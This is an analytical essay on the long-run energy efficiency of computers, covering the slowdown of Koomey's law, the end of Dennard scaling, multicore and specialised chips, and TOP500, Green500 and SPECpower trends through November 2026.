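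These data are not ideal for measuring the slowdown, though. For machines that Nordhaus had not covered, the team estimated speed by comparing each one with a Dell computer that he had covered, mostly using a theoretical rating calculated from the chip's specifications. The reference was a Dell from 2000 for machines from 1999 to 2004, and a Dell from 2006 for later machines. The newer Dell has 20 times the older one's rating but is only nine times as fast in Nordhaus's index. The same rating therefore gives less than half the estimated speed for machines after 2004. For example, a 2005 PC with a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 is estimated to be half as fast as a 2004 PC with a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4.

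If the team had kept the older reference throughout, the doubling time after 2000 would be about 1.8 years, and most of the slowdown would disappear. The figure of 2.6 years is probably more accurate, because theoretical ratings measure a chip's peak performance and tend to overstate the performance of newer designs. Still, the size of the slowdown depends worryingly heavily on the choice of a Dell as a reference.

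Better evidence comes from data that do not use Nordhaus's index. In *Electronic Design* in 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, reported that AMD's processors from 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. Servers tested with SPECpower, a benchmark that measures work and electricity together, roughly followed it too, with efficiency at full load doubling every 2.9 years from 2009 to 2016. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. All these doubling times are well above 1.57 years.

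Koomey and Naffziger use round doubling times of 1.5 years before the slowdown and 2.5 years after it, which give gains of 100-fold and 16-fold per decade. Over two decades, the slower rate leaves efficiency about 40 times lower than the faster one would. The 2009 forecast can already be checked against the servers, whose efficiency rose about fivefold in the seven years to 2016. At the old rate, it would have risen 22-fold.

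Writers still often quote the older number. Katti and colleagues, for example, define Koomey's law as a doubling every 1.57 years, although they add that the trend is flattening. Koomey is now building a new database of processors with colleagues at MIT. Its first chart, in Koomey (2026), *What's next for computing?*, shows the number of transistors on a CPU (a computer's main processor) falling behind a doubling every two years. The chart runs to 2025 but does not cover energy.

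### Efficiency in typical use

Most computers spend very little time at full load. Koomey and Naffziger estimate, from a standard test of battery life, that a laptop in ordinary office use runs at full load perhaps 1 or 2% of the time. They argue that the efficiency that matters for such machines is the average over real use, including idle and standby time. Koomey had discussed efficiency in all these modes in *A primer on the energy efficiency of computing* (2015), where he also warned that current technologies were approaching their limits.

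By the measure of typical-use efficiency, progress had hardly slowed. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook processors doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, with a projected doubling time of 1.5 years for the whole period to 2020. That of the SPECpower servers also doubled every 1.7 years, while their efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years.

No one has a good count of how many computations people's computers do in a year, so Koomey and Naffziger divide a notebook's maximum speed by its average power. This measure is questionable because it assumes that the share of capacity in use stays constant, so that a machine twice as fast does twice as much work. If someone replaces a laptop with one that is twice as fast and uses the same electricity over the year, the new laptop counts as twice as efficient even if its owner only writes the same letters on it. For servers,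 Koomey and Naffziger divide maximum speed by power at 10% load, which is reasonable for an ordinary company's machines. Large operators such as Google keep their servers much busier, and Koomey and Naffziger accept that the efficiency of these servers follows the slower full-load trend.

The fall in average power is real, but it is a different kind of progress from a cheaper computation. If a computer is active for a fraction u of the time, then

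average power = u × active power + (1 − u) × idle power

and the most that anyone can do about the second term is to reduce it to zero. Take an invented laptop that draws 20 watts when active, 2% of the time, and 2 watts when idle. Its average power is 0.4 + 1.96 = 2.36 watts. Eliminating idle power altogether would bring this down to 0.4 watts, an improvement of 5.9 times, or about two and a half doublings. After that, typical-use efficiency could improve only as fast as efficiency at full load.

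Idle savings can improve the invented laptop's typical-use efficiency by at most a factor of six, or about two and a half doublings. If typical-use efficiency doubles every 1.7 years and full-load efficiency every 2.9, idle savings have to supply the difference, about a quarter of a doubling a year, and would run out in ten or eleven years. Koomey and Naffziger expected the same thing to happen to real laptops, with active computation again taking most of the energy within the following decade. Physics limits full-load efficiency too, but that limit is many powers of ten away. Full-load efficiency is therefore the right series to compare with a physical limit, although typical-use efficiency is a better guide to a laptop's battery life.

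In servers, savings in idle power seem to have stalled by about 2017. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) analysed 676 SPECpower results for servers with Intel and AMD processors. In 2006 an idle server drew on average 70% as much power as a fully loaded one. The figure fell to 15.7% in 2017, then rose to 25.7% in 2024.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Tröpgen and colleagues suspect that caches and on-chip communication, which all the cores share, take a growing share of the power. Background tasks may also contribute, since the operating system runs a separate copy of some of them for each core and newer processors have far more cores to wake. Their search for correlations was inconclusive, partly because Intel's and AMD's machines differ so much. Idle power rose as a share of full power in Intel's machines and fell slightly in AMD's. Some recent servers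 still use very little power when idle, so the average had not reached a physical floor.

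## Why speed and efficiency rose together, and why they slowed

Dennard scaling explains how smaller transistors could make chips faster and more efficient at the same rate. It follows from the energy a circuit uses to switch between 0 and 1. Koomey attributes the slowdown after 2000 to the end of Dennard scaling.

### The energy of one switch

Almost all digital chips since the mid-1980s have used CMOS, a technology that combines two types of transistor. One type connects the output of a logic gate (a small circuit that computes a simple function such as AND) to the supply voltage, and the other connects it to ground. To change the output from 0 to 1, current has to charge the output wire and the inputs of the next gates. If these have capacitance C, meaning the charge they hold per volt, and the supply voltage is V, the charge is CV and the supply delivers energy of CV × V. Half of this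 energy turns to heat straight away. The other half stays on the wire until the output returns to 0, and then turns to heat too. So

energy per switch = CV²

power = (number of gates switching) × CV²f

where f is the clock frequency, the number of ticks per second that set the pace of the chip. Some authors write ½CV² because they count the rise and the fall separately.

Older circuits drew power whether or not they were switching. A CMOS gate draws almost none between switches, and even in a busy machine it is switching only about 1% of the time. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the move to CMOS cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. That is about five doublings of efficiency, even though CMOS gates were slower than the ones they replaced.

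### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions and voltages all shrink by the same factor k.

1. Each gate becomes k times shorter and k times narrower, so k² times as many fit on the same area.
2. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
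3. The current I also falls by k. The time needed to deliver the charge is CV/I, which changes by (1/k)(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k, so the clock can run k times as fast.
4. The energy per switch, CV², changes by (1/k)(1/k²) = 1/k³.

Power per unit area is the number of gates times capacitance times clock frequency times voltage squared. As the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) sets out, these factors cancel:

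k² × (1/k) × k × (1/k²) = 1

If an operation takes a fixed number of switches, operations per joule rise by a factor of k³. Operations per second per unit area rise by k² × k, which is also k³. A chip of a given size therefore gains speed and efficiency at the same rate, while its power stays constant.

The usual value of k is about √2, or 1.4, for each generation of chips. Transistor density then doubles, the clock runs 41% faster, and both speed and efficiency rise 2.8-fold. Moore's law alone would give only the doubling of density. If a new generation arrived every two years, efficiency would double every 1.3 years. If it arrived every three years, efficiency would double every two years. Koomey and his colleagues measured a doubling time of 1.5 years for personal computers, which lies between these figures, but the agreement is partly luck, because real chips did not follow the rule closely.

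### How real chips departed from the rule

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that chips would work with the rest of the system. Meanwhile, the smallest features shrank fourfold, from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Dennard's rule would have cut the voltage to 1.25 volts and the energy per switch 64-fold, but at a constant 5 volts the energy fell only fourfold. When the voltage did begin to fall, it fell roughly as the square root of the dimensions. At that rate, the energy per switch halves with each generation, instead of falling 2.8-fold as it would under Dennard's rule.

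Designers also raised clock frequencies faster than gates sped up. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–04. Clocks had therefore sped up roughly four times as much as gates. Much of the increase came from pipelining, in which a processor handles instructions in stages, like an assembly line, with less work in each stage.

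This made processors faster but less efficient than they could have been. Intel's Pentium 4 is about six times as fast as its i486 would be if both used the same transistors, but it draws 23 times the power, so it uses about four times the energy per instruction. Transistors were improving quickly enough to outweigh this loss. Processor power still rose, from a few watts in the early 1980s, when 7 watts seemed a lot, to around 130 watts, which is about as much as air cooling can remove.

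The power of whole personal computers, however, hardly changed over the same period. This is probably because the processor used little of an early PC's power, so its share could grow while the total stayed level. Koomey and colleagues point out that disk drives, network cards and power-supply losses also add to a computer's electricity use, and need not improve at the same rate as the chips. When these dominate, a faster processor raises the computer's measured efficiency even if the processor's energy per operation stays the same. The near-equality of the two PC trends is therefore not a clean test of Dennard's rule.

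### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier meant to stop them. Leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold.

Threshold voltages were originally around 800 millivolts. Halving the threshold to 400 millivolts multiplies leakage by 10,000, and lowering it by another 100 millivolts brings the total increase to a factor of 100,000. Designers could ignore this growth for many generations because leakage was negligible at first. According to the National Research Council, leakage began to take a noticeable share of chip power at the 130-nanometre and 90-nanometre generations of the early 2000s, and reductions in both threshold and supply voltage slowed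 dramatically.

Designers could have kept lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but gates would have become slower, because the current through a transistor is roughly proportional to the difference between the two. Suppose a gate has a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts. Lowering the supply to 0.7 volts halves the energy per switch but makes each switch take 22% longer. Lowering it to 0.4 volts cuts the energy by 84%, but each switch takes 2.8 times as long, and current leaks for that whole time. Under Dennard scaling, the same change had improved both speed and efficiency, but now designers had to trade one for the other.

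*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) recounts that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to 10% at 100 nanometres, and that in the early 2000s the industry's roadmap expected it to dominate by the end of the decade. It did not, and one analysis from 2014 put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy. This doesn't count against the explanation, since the forecast failed largely because designers stopped lowering thresholds, which kept the supply voltage near 1 volt. They later also changed the shape of the transistor to leak less.

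New materials do not remove the problem, because any device that controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier leaks in the same way, including transistors made from nanotubes or graphene. In one comparison of exotic materials cited by the National Research Council, the best was only about twice as good as silicon at the same power. Researchers have tried devices that work on other principles, but tunnelling transistors tend to carry too little current to be fast, and the contacts in tiny mechanical relays can stick.

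### Shrinking at a fixed voltage

With V constant, the energy per switch falls only in proportion to C, by a factor of k. The table compares the two cases for one generation, assuming clock frequency rises in proportion to gate speed.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | With k = √2 | Voltage fixed | With k = √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | k² | 2 | k² | 2 |
| Clock frequency | k | 1.4 | k | 1.4 |
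| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.35 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Operations per joule | k³ | 2.8 | k | 1.4 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | k² | 2 |
| Speed per unit area at constant power | k³ | 2.8 | k | 1.4 |

Efficiency now takes two generations to double. At two years per generation that is four years, three times as long as under Dennard's rule.

The power of a fully active chip doubles with each generation, but a processor already at the limit of its cooling cannot use more power. The designer can run only half of the new chip at the higher clock frequency, or all of it at 71% of the old frequency. Both give 1.4 times the speed, because at constant power, speed can grow only as fast as efficiency. If designers keep the clock frequency the same, the share of the chip that they can power falls to 71% after one generation and 25% after four. Engineers call the unpowered part "dark silicon". In practice,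 designers fill much of it with memory, which switches rarely, or slow the clock when every part of the chip is busy.

Since 2000, measured efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, compared with the four years expected from shrinking transistors alone. Over a decade, that is a 13-fold gain instead of 5.7-fold, so other changes supplied the remaining factor of about 2.3. Lowering the supply voltage from 1.5 volts to 1 would be enough by itself, since 1.5² is 2.25, and designers did keep lowering the voltage a little. They also replaced the power-hungry designs of the Pentium 4 era with simpler ones and built processors that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. It is hard to say how much each change contributed.

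The National Research Council estimated that simpler designs could cut energy per instruction by at most a factor of about ten compared with the fastest single processors, and probably by less once memory and communication are included. A tenfold saving equals 3.3 doublings of efficiency. Those doublings and the gains from shrinking transistors would together have kept efficiency doubling every year and a half for only eight years.

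### What replaced faster clocks

The IBM PC of 1981 ran at just under 5 megahertz, and the fastest Pentium 4 of 2002 ran at about 3 gigahertz. At that rate of growth, desktop processors would have reached some 400 gigahertz by 2018, but they ran at around 4 gigahertz. The National Research Council found that clock frequency and chip power had both grown exponentially for years before levelling off, and that frequency stopped rising mainly because faster clocks used more power than was economical.

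Growth in the speed of a single processor also slowed. Speed on the SPEC benchmarks grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, then by about 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, 12% until 2015 and 4% until 2018. The doubling time therefore lengthened from under two years to about 18. The true slowdown was probably a little worse, because some of the later growth came from compilers that automatically spread a test meant for one processor over several.

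Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4 show why this saves energy. After adjusting for improvements in the transistors, their power consumption grew in proportion to speed raised to the exponent 1.73. A core with half the speed therefore needs only 30% of the power, and two such cores match the original's total speed with 60% of its power. Using the transistors to enlarge a single core is less effective, because doubling its transistors made it only about 50% faster. Intel's engineers called this pattern Pollack's rule.

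In *Yearly Update*, a Sandia National Laboratories study of supercomputers, Kogge and Resnick (2014) averaged the ten fastest machines of each year. Before 2004, clock frequencies rose steadily and each socket (the place on a circuit board for one processor chip) held one core. After 2004, clock frequencies were essentially flat and the number of cores per socket rose about 1.3-fold a year. The machines' speed grew about 1.8-fold a year throughout, so a chart of speed alone would not show this change. After 2004, the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year had to come from more sockets and more arithmetic per core in each clock cycle.

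Most software could not use the extra cores so easily. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that some steps of a program have to wait for earlier ones. If a fraction s of the running time on one core is serial in this way, and n cores share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1/[s + (1 − s)/n]

Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 10% serial runs 8.8 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, and can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores are added. A program that is 1% serial runs 39 times as fast on 64 cores. Serial code can also reduce energy efficiency. If the waiting cores keep drawing full power, the 1% serial program uses 64/39, or about 1.6, times as much energy on 64 cores as on one.

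Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size, as it does for someone waiting for one fixed task to finish. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with larger machines usually solve larger problems, and that the parallel part tends to grow with the data while the serial part hardly grows. If 1% of the running time *on the 64-core machine* is serial, the machine does 63 times as much work as one core would in the same time. Gustafson's account better describes weather models, large simulations and the training of AI systems, and it helps to explain why supercomputers kept their pace of improvement when single processors did not.

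Specialised chips save energy by omitting whatever a task doesn't need and by passing each result directly to the next unit instead of storing it and fetching it back. Among chips with features of 0.18 to 0.25 micrometres, those designed for one application were about a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors, according to the National Research Council. The comparison is rough, since an operation may be simpler on one chip than on another. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated a smaller gain for a whole machine. By their estimate, a climate supercomputer with custom chips would need 2.5 megawatts, compared with 179 megawatts for an equally fast one with general-purpose processors.

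A thousandfold gain equals about ten doublings, but designers can move a task from general-purpose to specialised hardware only once. The move steepens any data series that spans it, as does a switch to lower precision. Cost also limits specialisation. Around 2010, a custom chip cost $20 million to $50 million to design, so it made sense only for tasks that many people needed or that a few would pay a great deal for.

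### The energy cost of wires

Specialised arithmetic does little for the efficiency of a program that spends most of its energy fetching data. In most programs for ordinary processors, the memory system uses more energy than the processor, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016). The efficiency of such a program would less than double even if the processor used no energy. Accelerators achieve large gains only when the main memory is mostly idle, which requires a task that reuses the same data many times.

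Moving data costs energy because every wire has capacitance. Ho and colleagues collect estimates for modern chips, here in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

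By these figures, sending a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 64 times as much energy as performing an operation on it, and reading it from main memory takes over 500 times as much. A chip has to use each number it reads in about 500 operations before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the reading. The estimates come from different sources and depend on the hardware, so only the rough ratios are meaningful.

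Wires benefit less than transistors from shrinking. A wire's capacitance is about 2 picofarads per centimetre and has barely changed between chip generations. Making wires narrower reduces their capacitance only a little and increases their resistance, which delays the signal. Better insulating materials could lower the capacitance by perhaps a factor of four, but many are too brittle for chip manufacturing.

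Dennard's derivation works for wires inside a gate or a small circuit because they get shorter as the circuit shrinks. A wire that crosses the whole chip stays the same length if the chip stays the same size. At a fixed voltage, the energy to send a bit along it doesn't fall, while the energy of a gate falls by a factor of k. Long wires therefore use more energy relative to gates with each generation. Larger designs also need more connections, and modern chips contain kilometres of wire. By 2004, one study cited by Ho and colleagues attributed about half of switching power to wires, and they think the share has probably grown since. If so, even the doubling every four years from the fixed-voltage calculation is too optimistic for a chip that does much long-distance communication.

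### The period that Dennard scaling explains

Speed and efficiency also rose together in vacuum-tube computers, before engineers could shrink transistors on a chip. Designers made these computers faster by using smaller tubes and reducing capacitance and current, and Koomey and colleagues note that the same changes reduced power. Heat made tubes fail, which gave them another reason to save energy. As with transistors, a smaller capacitance took less time and less energy to charge. But a tube also needed a hot filament that drew power even when the tube wasn't switching, and no rule set how much efficiency should improve for a given gain in speed.

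Only Dennard scaling predicts that speed and energy efficiency will grow at the same rate, and it depends on falling voltage. In CMOS chips, voltage fell substantially from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, but even then more slowly than the rule required. The rule can therefore explain little more than a decade of the record since 1946. Extending the older growth rate past the early 2000s requires another mechanism to replace falling voltage, and neither extra cores nor specialised chips can do so indefinitely.

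## Benchmark rankings of supercomputers and servers

Since 1993, the TOP500 has ranked the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit a Linpack result, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the speeds of large computers in this period from old surveys and manuals. Linpack measures how long a machine takes to solve a system of n linear equations. The score is the number of operations in the task, about 2n³/3, divided by that time. Every machine has to solve the system to FP64 accuracy, so scores from 1993 and 2026 can be compared directly, whereas the longer histories had to link results from different tests.

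The Green500, founded in 2007, ranks the same machines by Linpack operations per joule. Its speed and power figures come from the same run, whereas Koomey and colleagues had to combine speeds from one source with power figures from another. *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing* (Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues, 2013) sets out the rules for measuring power. Operators take a reading at least once a second, for a minute or a fifth of the main calculation, whichever is longer. Power use falls near the end of a run, so anyone who measures less than 90% of the calculation has to leave out the last tenth. Without this rule, a laboratory could overstate its machine's efficiency by measuring only the end of the run.

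TOP500 (2026) notes that small machines have a slight advantage in the Green500 because efficiency tends to fall as a system grows. Among three machines of the same design, KAIROS draws 46 kilowatts and achieves 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt, JETI draws 1,311 kilowatts and achieves 68.0, and the exascale JUPITER Booster draws 15,800 kilowatts and achieves 63.3. JUPITER Booster's efficiency is 14% lower than that of KAIROS, a difference equal to about half a year of progress at the usual rate, so size adds some scatter to the rankings but cannot create a trend.

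### Growth in the TOP500

In November 2014 TOP500 reported that the machine ranked 500th on its list had "systematically lagged behind historical trends" for six years. The score needed to enter the list grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that. The November lists of 2014, 2020 and 2026 extend the comparison.

| Period | Growth per year, 500th machine | Growth per year, all 500 combined |
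|---|---|---|
| 1994–2008 | 90% | – |
| 2008–2014 | 55% | – |
| 2014–2020 | 43% | 41% |
| 2020–2026 | 14% | 42% |

The entry score rose from 0.153 petaflop/s in 2014 to 1.32 in 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), and to 2.857 in 2026. Its doubling time has lengthened from 13 months before 2008 to more than five years. The total score rose from 0.309 exaflop/s in 2014 to 2.43 in 2020 and 19.57 in 2026, doubling every two years in both periods.

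The entry score depends heavily on how often people replace their machines. If nobody bought a supercomputer for a year, the 500th machine would keep the same score, however good the newest chips were. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) found that the average machine was staying on the list three times as long as in 2008. Electricity is one likely reason, because a computer centre that has used up its power supply has to build a larger facility, rent capacity elsewhere or wait for more efficient hardware.

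After 2008, large government-funded machines grew faster than the more numerous commercial ones, according to the news site The Next Platform, so a few very large machines came to supply a growing share of the list's total performance. Five exascale machines now supply 38% of it.

The best evidence on the fastest machines is a 2019 study by Koomey, Zachary Schmidt and Samuel Naffziger, which AMD commissioned. According to Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, they counted each machine only once, in the year it started work, because old machines otherwise reappear on later lists as they fall in rank. The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* reports that the speed of the fastest machine doubled every 0.97 years from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.34 years after that. A single trend line through both periods would give a doubling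 time of 1.35 years, which matches neither.

### Speed, efficiency and power

Prieto and colleagues analysed thirty TOP500 lists from 2008 to 2023 and found that speed doubled every 1.85 years, compared with the 2.29 years already given for efficiency. Their analysis covered 9,682 machines, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024). The lists contain 15,000 entries, so the team must have left out at least a third of them, perhaps for lack of power figures.

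Since speed is efficiency times power, the two rates together imply a growth rate for power:

1/1.85 − 1/2.29 = 0.104 doublings a year

Power would then double every 9.6 years, or grow 7.5% a year, but this calculation is valid only if both rates describe the same machines. In their summary, Prieto and colleagues give 2.29 years as the doubling time for *maximum* efficiency and 1.85 years as the doubling time for "performance", which could mean that of the fastest machine, the average or the total. The most efficient machine is rarely the fastest. KAIROS has about one seven-hundredth of LineShine's speed, so dividing LineShine's speed by KAIROS's efficiency wouldn't give the power of either machine.

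Direct power figures give conflicting trends. The largest power draw on the list was about 2 megawatts in 2007 and 17.8 in 2017, according to Feldman (whose article prints kilowatts, an obvious slip), and LineShine now draws 42.2, which amounts to a doubling every 4.3 years. But Koomey and his co-authors, who did match speed and efficiency for the fastest machine, found that from 2009 to 2019 its speed doubled every 2.3 years and its efficiency every 2.1, which implies that its power draw fell slightly. Because the result depends so much on the choice of years and machines, the figure of 9.6 years deserves little weight.

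The estimates for efficiency agree much better. Koomey's group found a doubling time of 2.1 years for the fastest machine, the top tenth of the list and the whole list, although the fit was looser for the larger groups. The average efficiency of the five most efficient machines rose from 2.24 gigaflop/s per watt in November 2012 to 25.1 in November 2020, a doubling every 2.3 years. Supercomputer efficiency therefore doubled more slowly than the 1.57 years given by Koomey's law, but a little faster than the efficiency of ordinary computers after 2000.

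Subramaniam and colleagues averaged the efficiency of the five best machines on each of the eight Green500 lists from June 2009 to November 2012 and fitted a straight line to the averages on a linear scale. The line had an R² of 0.96 and gave a forecast of 6.93 gigaflop/s per watt for 2020. The true figure was 3.6 times as high. Koomey's law, with a doubling every 1.57 years from 2012, would have given 77 gigaflop/s per watt, about three times the true figure. Three and a half years of data is too little to distinguish linear from exponential growth, even with an excellent fit.

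### Servers

SPECpower covers servers more like those an ordinary company runs. Its workload imitates business transaction processing. The test first measures the highest transaction rate a server can sustain, then lowers the load in steps of 10% down to zero and records the power at each step. One run therefore gives efficiency at full and partial load, as well as idle power.

Tröpgen and colleagues analysed 676 of the 1,017 published results, excluding those with errors or inconsistencies and those from unusual processors or machines with more than two processors. They found that efficiency rose throughout the sixteen years, but so did power use. At full load, servers released up to 2010 drew an average of 119 watts per processor, and those released from 2022 onwards drew 303. Unlike personal computers, servers became faster partly by using more power. This can't go on indefinitely, because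 air cooling becomes impractical at around 400 watts per processor.

An idle server does no work, so its efficiency is zero by definition. The useful comparison is between full and partial load. If idle power is a fraction i of full power, and power rises in a straight line with the load u, then

efficiency at load u ÷ efficiency at full load = u/[i + (1 − i)u]

A server at 10% load would have had 14% of its full-load efficiency with the average idle fraction of 2006 (70%), 41% with that of 2017 (16%) and 30% with that of 2024 (26%). These figures are rough, because real power curves aren't straight. From 2012, for example, Intel servers were on average slightly more efficient at 70 to 90% load than at full load. Tröpgen and colleagues think this is partly because processors at full load entered "turbo" modes, which use much more energy for a little extra speed.

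Although SPECpower's rules have stayed the same, the sample of servers has changed. Manufacturers decide which servers to submit, and between 2013 and 2017 they submitted only about 15 a year, a third of the average for the whole period. AMD's share of results rose from 13% before 2018 to 31% afterwards, and AMD processors account for 98 of the 100 most efficient results. Some of the recent improvement may therefore reflect changes in which servers were submitted.

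The choice of task also affects the comparison. Tröpgen and colleagues compared two Lenovo servers whose processors have similar power ratings. The one with an AMD processor scored 2.09 times as high as the Intel one on SPECpower but only 1.53 times as high on a floating-point benchmark. They conclude that the SPECpower efficiency trend does not hold for floating-point work, or for machines with accelerators, which SPECpower doesn't cover.

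### The rankings in November 2026

The ten fastest machines in November 2026 were the same as in June, with LineShine still first, and the ten most efficient were also unchanged. The combined speed of the TOP500 list grew by only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". The list a year earlier had 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

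Because LineShine arrived in the first half, the total still grew by about 30% over the full year, compared with the usual 41 or 42%. TOP500 also reported unusually low turnover in 2014 and again in 2020, when it wrote of a "flattening performance growth curve". Yet the total grew about eightfold in the six years after each of those lists, so one weak list is poor evidence of a lasting change.

The Green500 is a different matter.

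| List | Most efficient machine | Gigaflop/s per watt | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Beacon | 2.50 | Intel Xeon Phi |
| November 2020 | NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD | 26.2 | NVIDIA A100 |
| November 2024 | JEDI | 72.73 | NVIDIA GH200 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS | 73.28 | NVIDIA GH200 |
| November 2026 | KAIROS | 73.28 | NVIDIA GH200 |

The energy-efficiency record rose 29-fold between 2012 and 2024, doubling every two and a half years. TOP500 ranked JEDI first in November 2024, and TOP500 (2025) ranked KAIROS slightly ahead of it a year later. The record rose by less than 1% in the two years to November 2026, when it would have reached about 133 gigaflop/s per watt at the rate that Prieto and colleagues measured. Even the small gain probably doesn't reflect better technology, because KAIROS has the same design as JEDI and is a third smaller.

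### Why the records stopped rising

Slower technological progress explains part of the long decline in growth. The Next Platform estimates that, on the old trend, the fastest machine of late 2025 would have had a theoretical peak of about 8 exaflop/s, nearly three times El Capitan's. Entering the list would have required more than 10 petaflop/s, about four times the current threshold. Much of this gap comes from the slowdown that began around 2008, long before AI companies were buying most of the world's accelerators. But a gradual slowdown does not explain well why the record rose 2.8-fold between 2020 and 2024 and then stopped rising.

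TOP500 blames the AI boom for the shortage of new supercomputers, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). It argues that the largest cloud companies have made memory and other components hard for anyone else to buy, and that technology has not slowed. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The explanation is plausible, since a machine near the top of the list needs thousands of accelerators.

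It doesn't explain the Green500 nearly as well. Judging by its core count, KAIROS contains only about 64 GH200 chips, and a manufacturer with a more efficient chip could surely spare 64 of them to take the record. Machines with newer chips have since joined the TOP500. SoftBank's CHIE-4, with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, entered in 17th place in November 2025. Lux, an American government machine with more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, entered in 14th place a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Neither is among the ten most efficient machines, although the comparison is imperfect because the list's power figures are less complete than its speed figures.

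The more convincing explanation is that chip designers no longer prioritize FP64. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) notes that Blackwell was the first generation of high-end GPUs in which FP64 speed fell while every other format kept improving. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's B200 at 40 teraflop/s in FP64, its B300 at only 1.3 and its newer Rubin at 33. It lists AMD's MI355X at 78.6, but its successor for AI, the MI455X, at only 5.

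NVIDIA rates the B200's power at about a kilowatt, so even at its theoretical peak the chip reaches only about 40 gigaflop/s per watt at FP64. KAIROS, which uses an older chip, achieves 73 in an actual run, even counting the power used by the rest of the computer. The B200 is therefore less efficient by the Green500's measure, although it is far better at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

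NVIDIA's official path to FP64-equivalent matrix arithmetic is emulation, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). The software splits each matrix of 64-bit numbers into several matrices of 8-bit numbers, multiplies those and combines the results. NVIDIA quotes 200 teraflop/s for Rubin with this method, six times its native FP64 speed.

Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD are sceptical of emulation, having found it faster than native FP64 on the B200 only for large matrices, and sometimes needing about three times as much memory. They estimate that it suits fewer than 10% of scientific workloads, because most don't consist mainly of multiplying large, dense matrices. AMD competes with NVIDIA, but its own MI455X has even less native FP64 speed than Rubin, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the criticism. Linpack is one of the few tasks that consist mostly of such multiplications.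 If the rankings treated emulated and native results the same, the Green500 record could jump without any benefit to most scientific programs.

Missing machines distort the TOP500 too. China had 212 systems on the list in November 2020 and only 18 in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny. LineShine is a rare exception. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) mentions several Chinese exascale-class systems known to exist but missing from the list. Cloud companies have little reason to take part, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois refuses to.

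The share of missing machines has grown, which affects the growth rate in a way that a constant share would not. If China still had about 200 machines on the list, many of today's lowest entries would drop off, so some of the slowdown in the entry score since 2020 comes from China listing fewer machines. The missing machines matter less for the Green500, because LineShine achieves only 52 gigaflop/s per watt, which gives no reason to think that unlisted Chinese machines are more efficient than KAIROS.

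### Rankings and the technological frontier

A Linpack record sets only a lower limit on what technology can do. It shows what a machine achieved when someone built it and ran the test. A better machine may exist without appearing on the list, or may be possible but not worth the money to build.

The record also covers only one task. LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), but less than 1% on the memory-bound HPCG, where it also ranks first. Koomey, who relied on Linpack for the 2019 study, calls the benchmark "ancient" and not very representative of real work.

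While manufacturers competed to make FP64 arithmetic faster and cheaper, the Green500 leader was probably close to the best that anyone could build, but that is no longer a safe assumption. A logistic curve fitted to the leaders up to November 2026 would probably give a ceiling not far above 73 gigaflop/s per watt, but this would mainly reflect what chip designers chose to build after the GH200. A single efficient new FP64 chip could make the estimate obsolete. TOP500 expects the next change at the top when results are ready from the next generation of large, energy-efficient machines.

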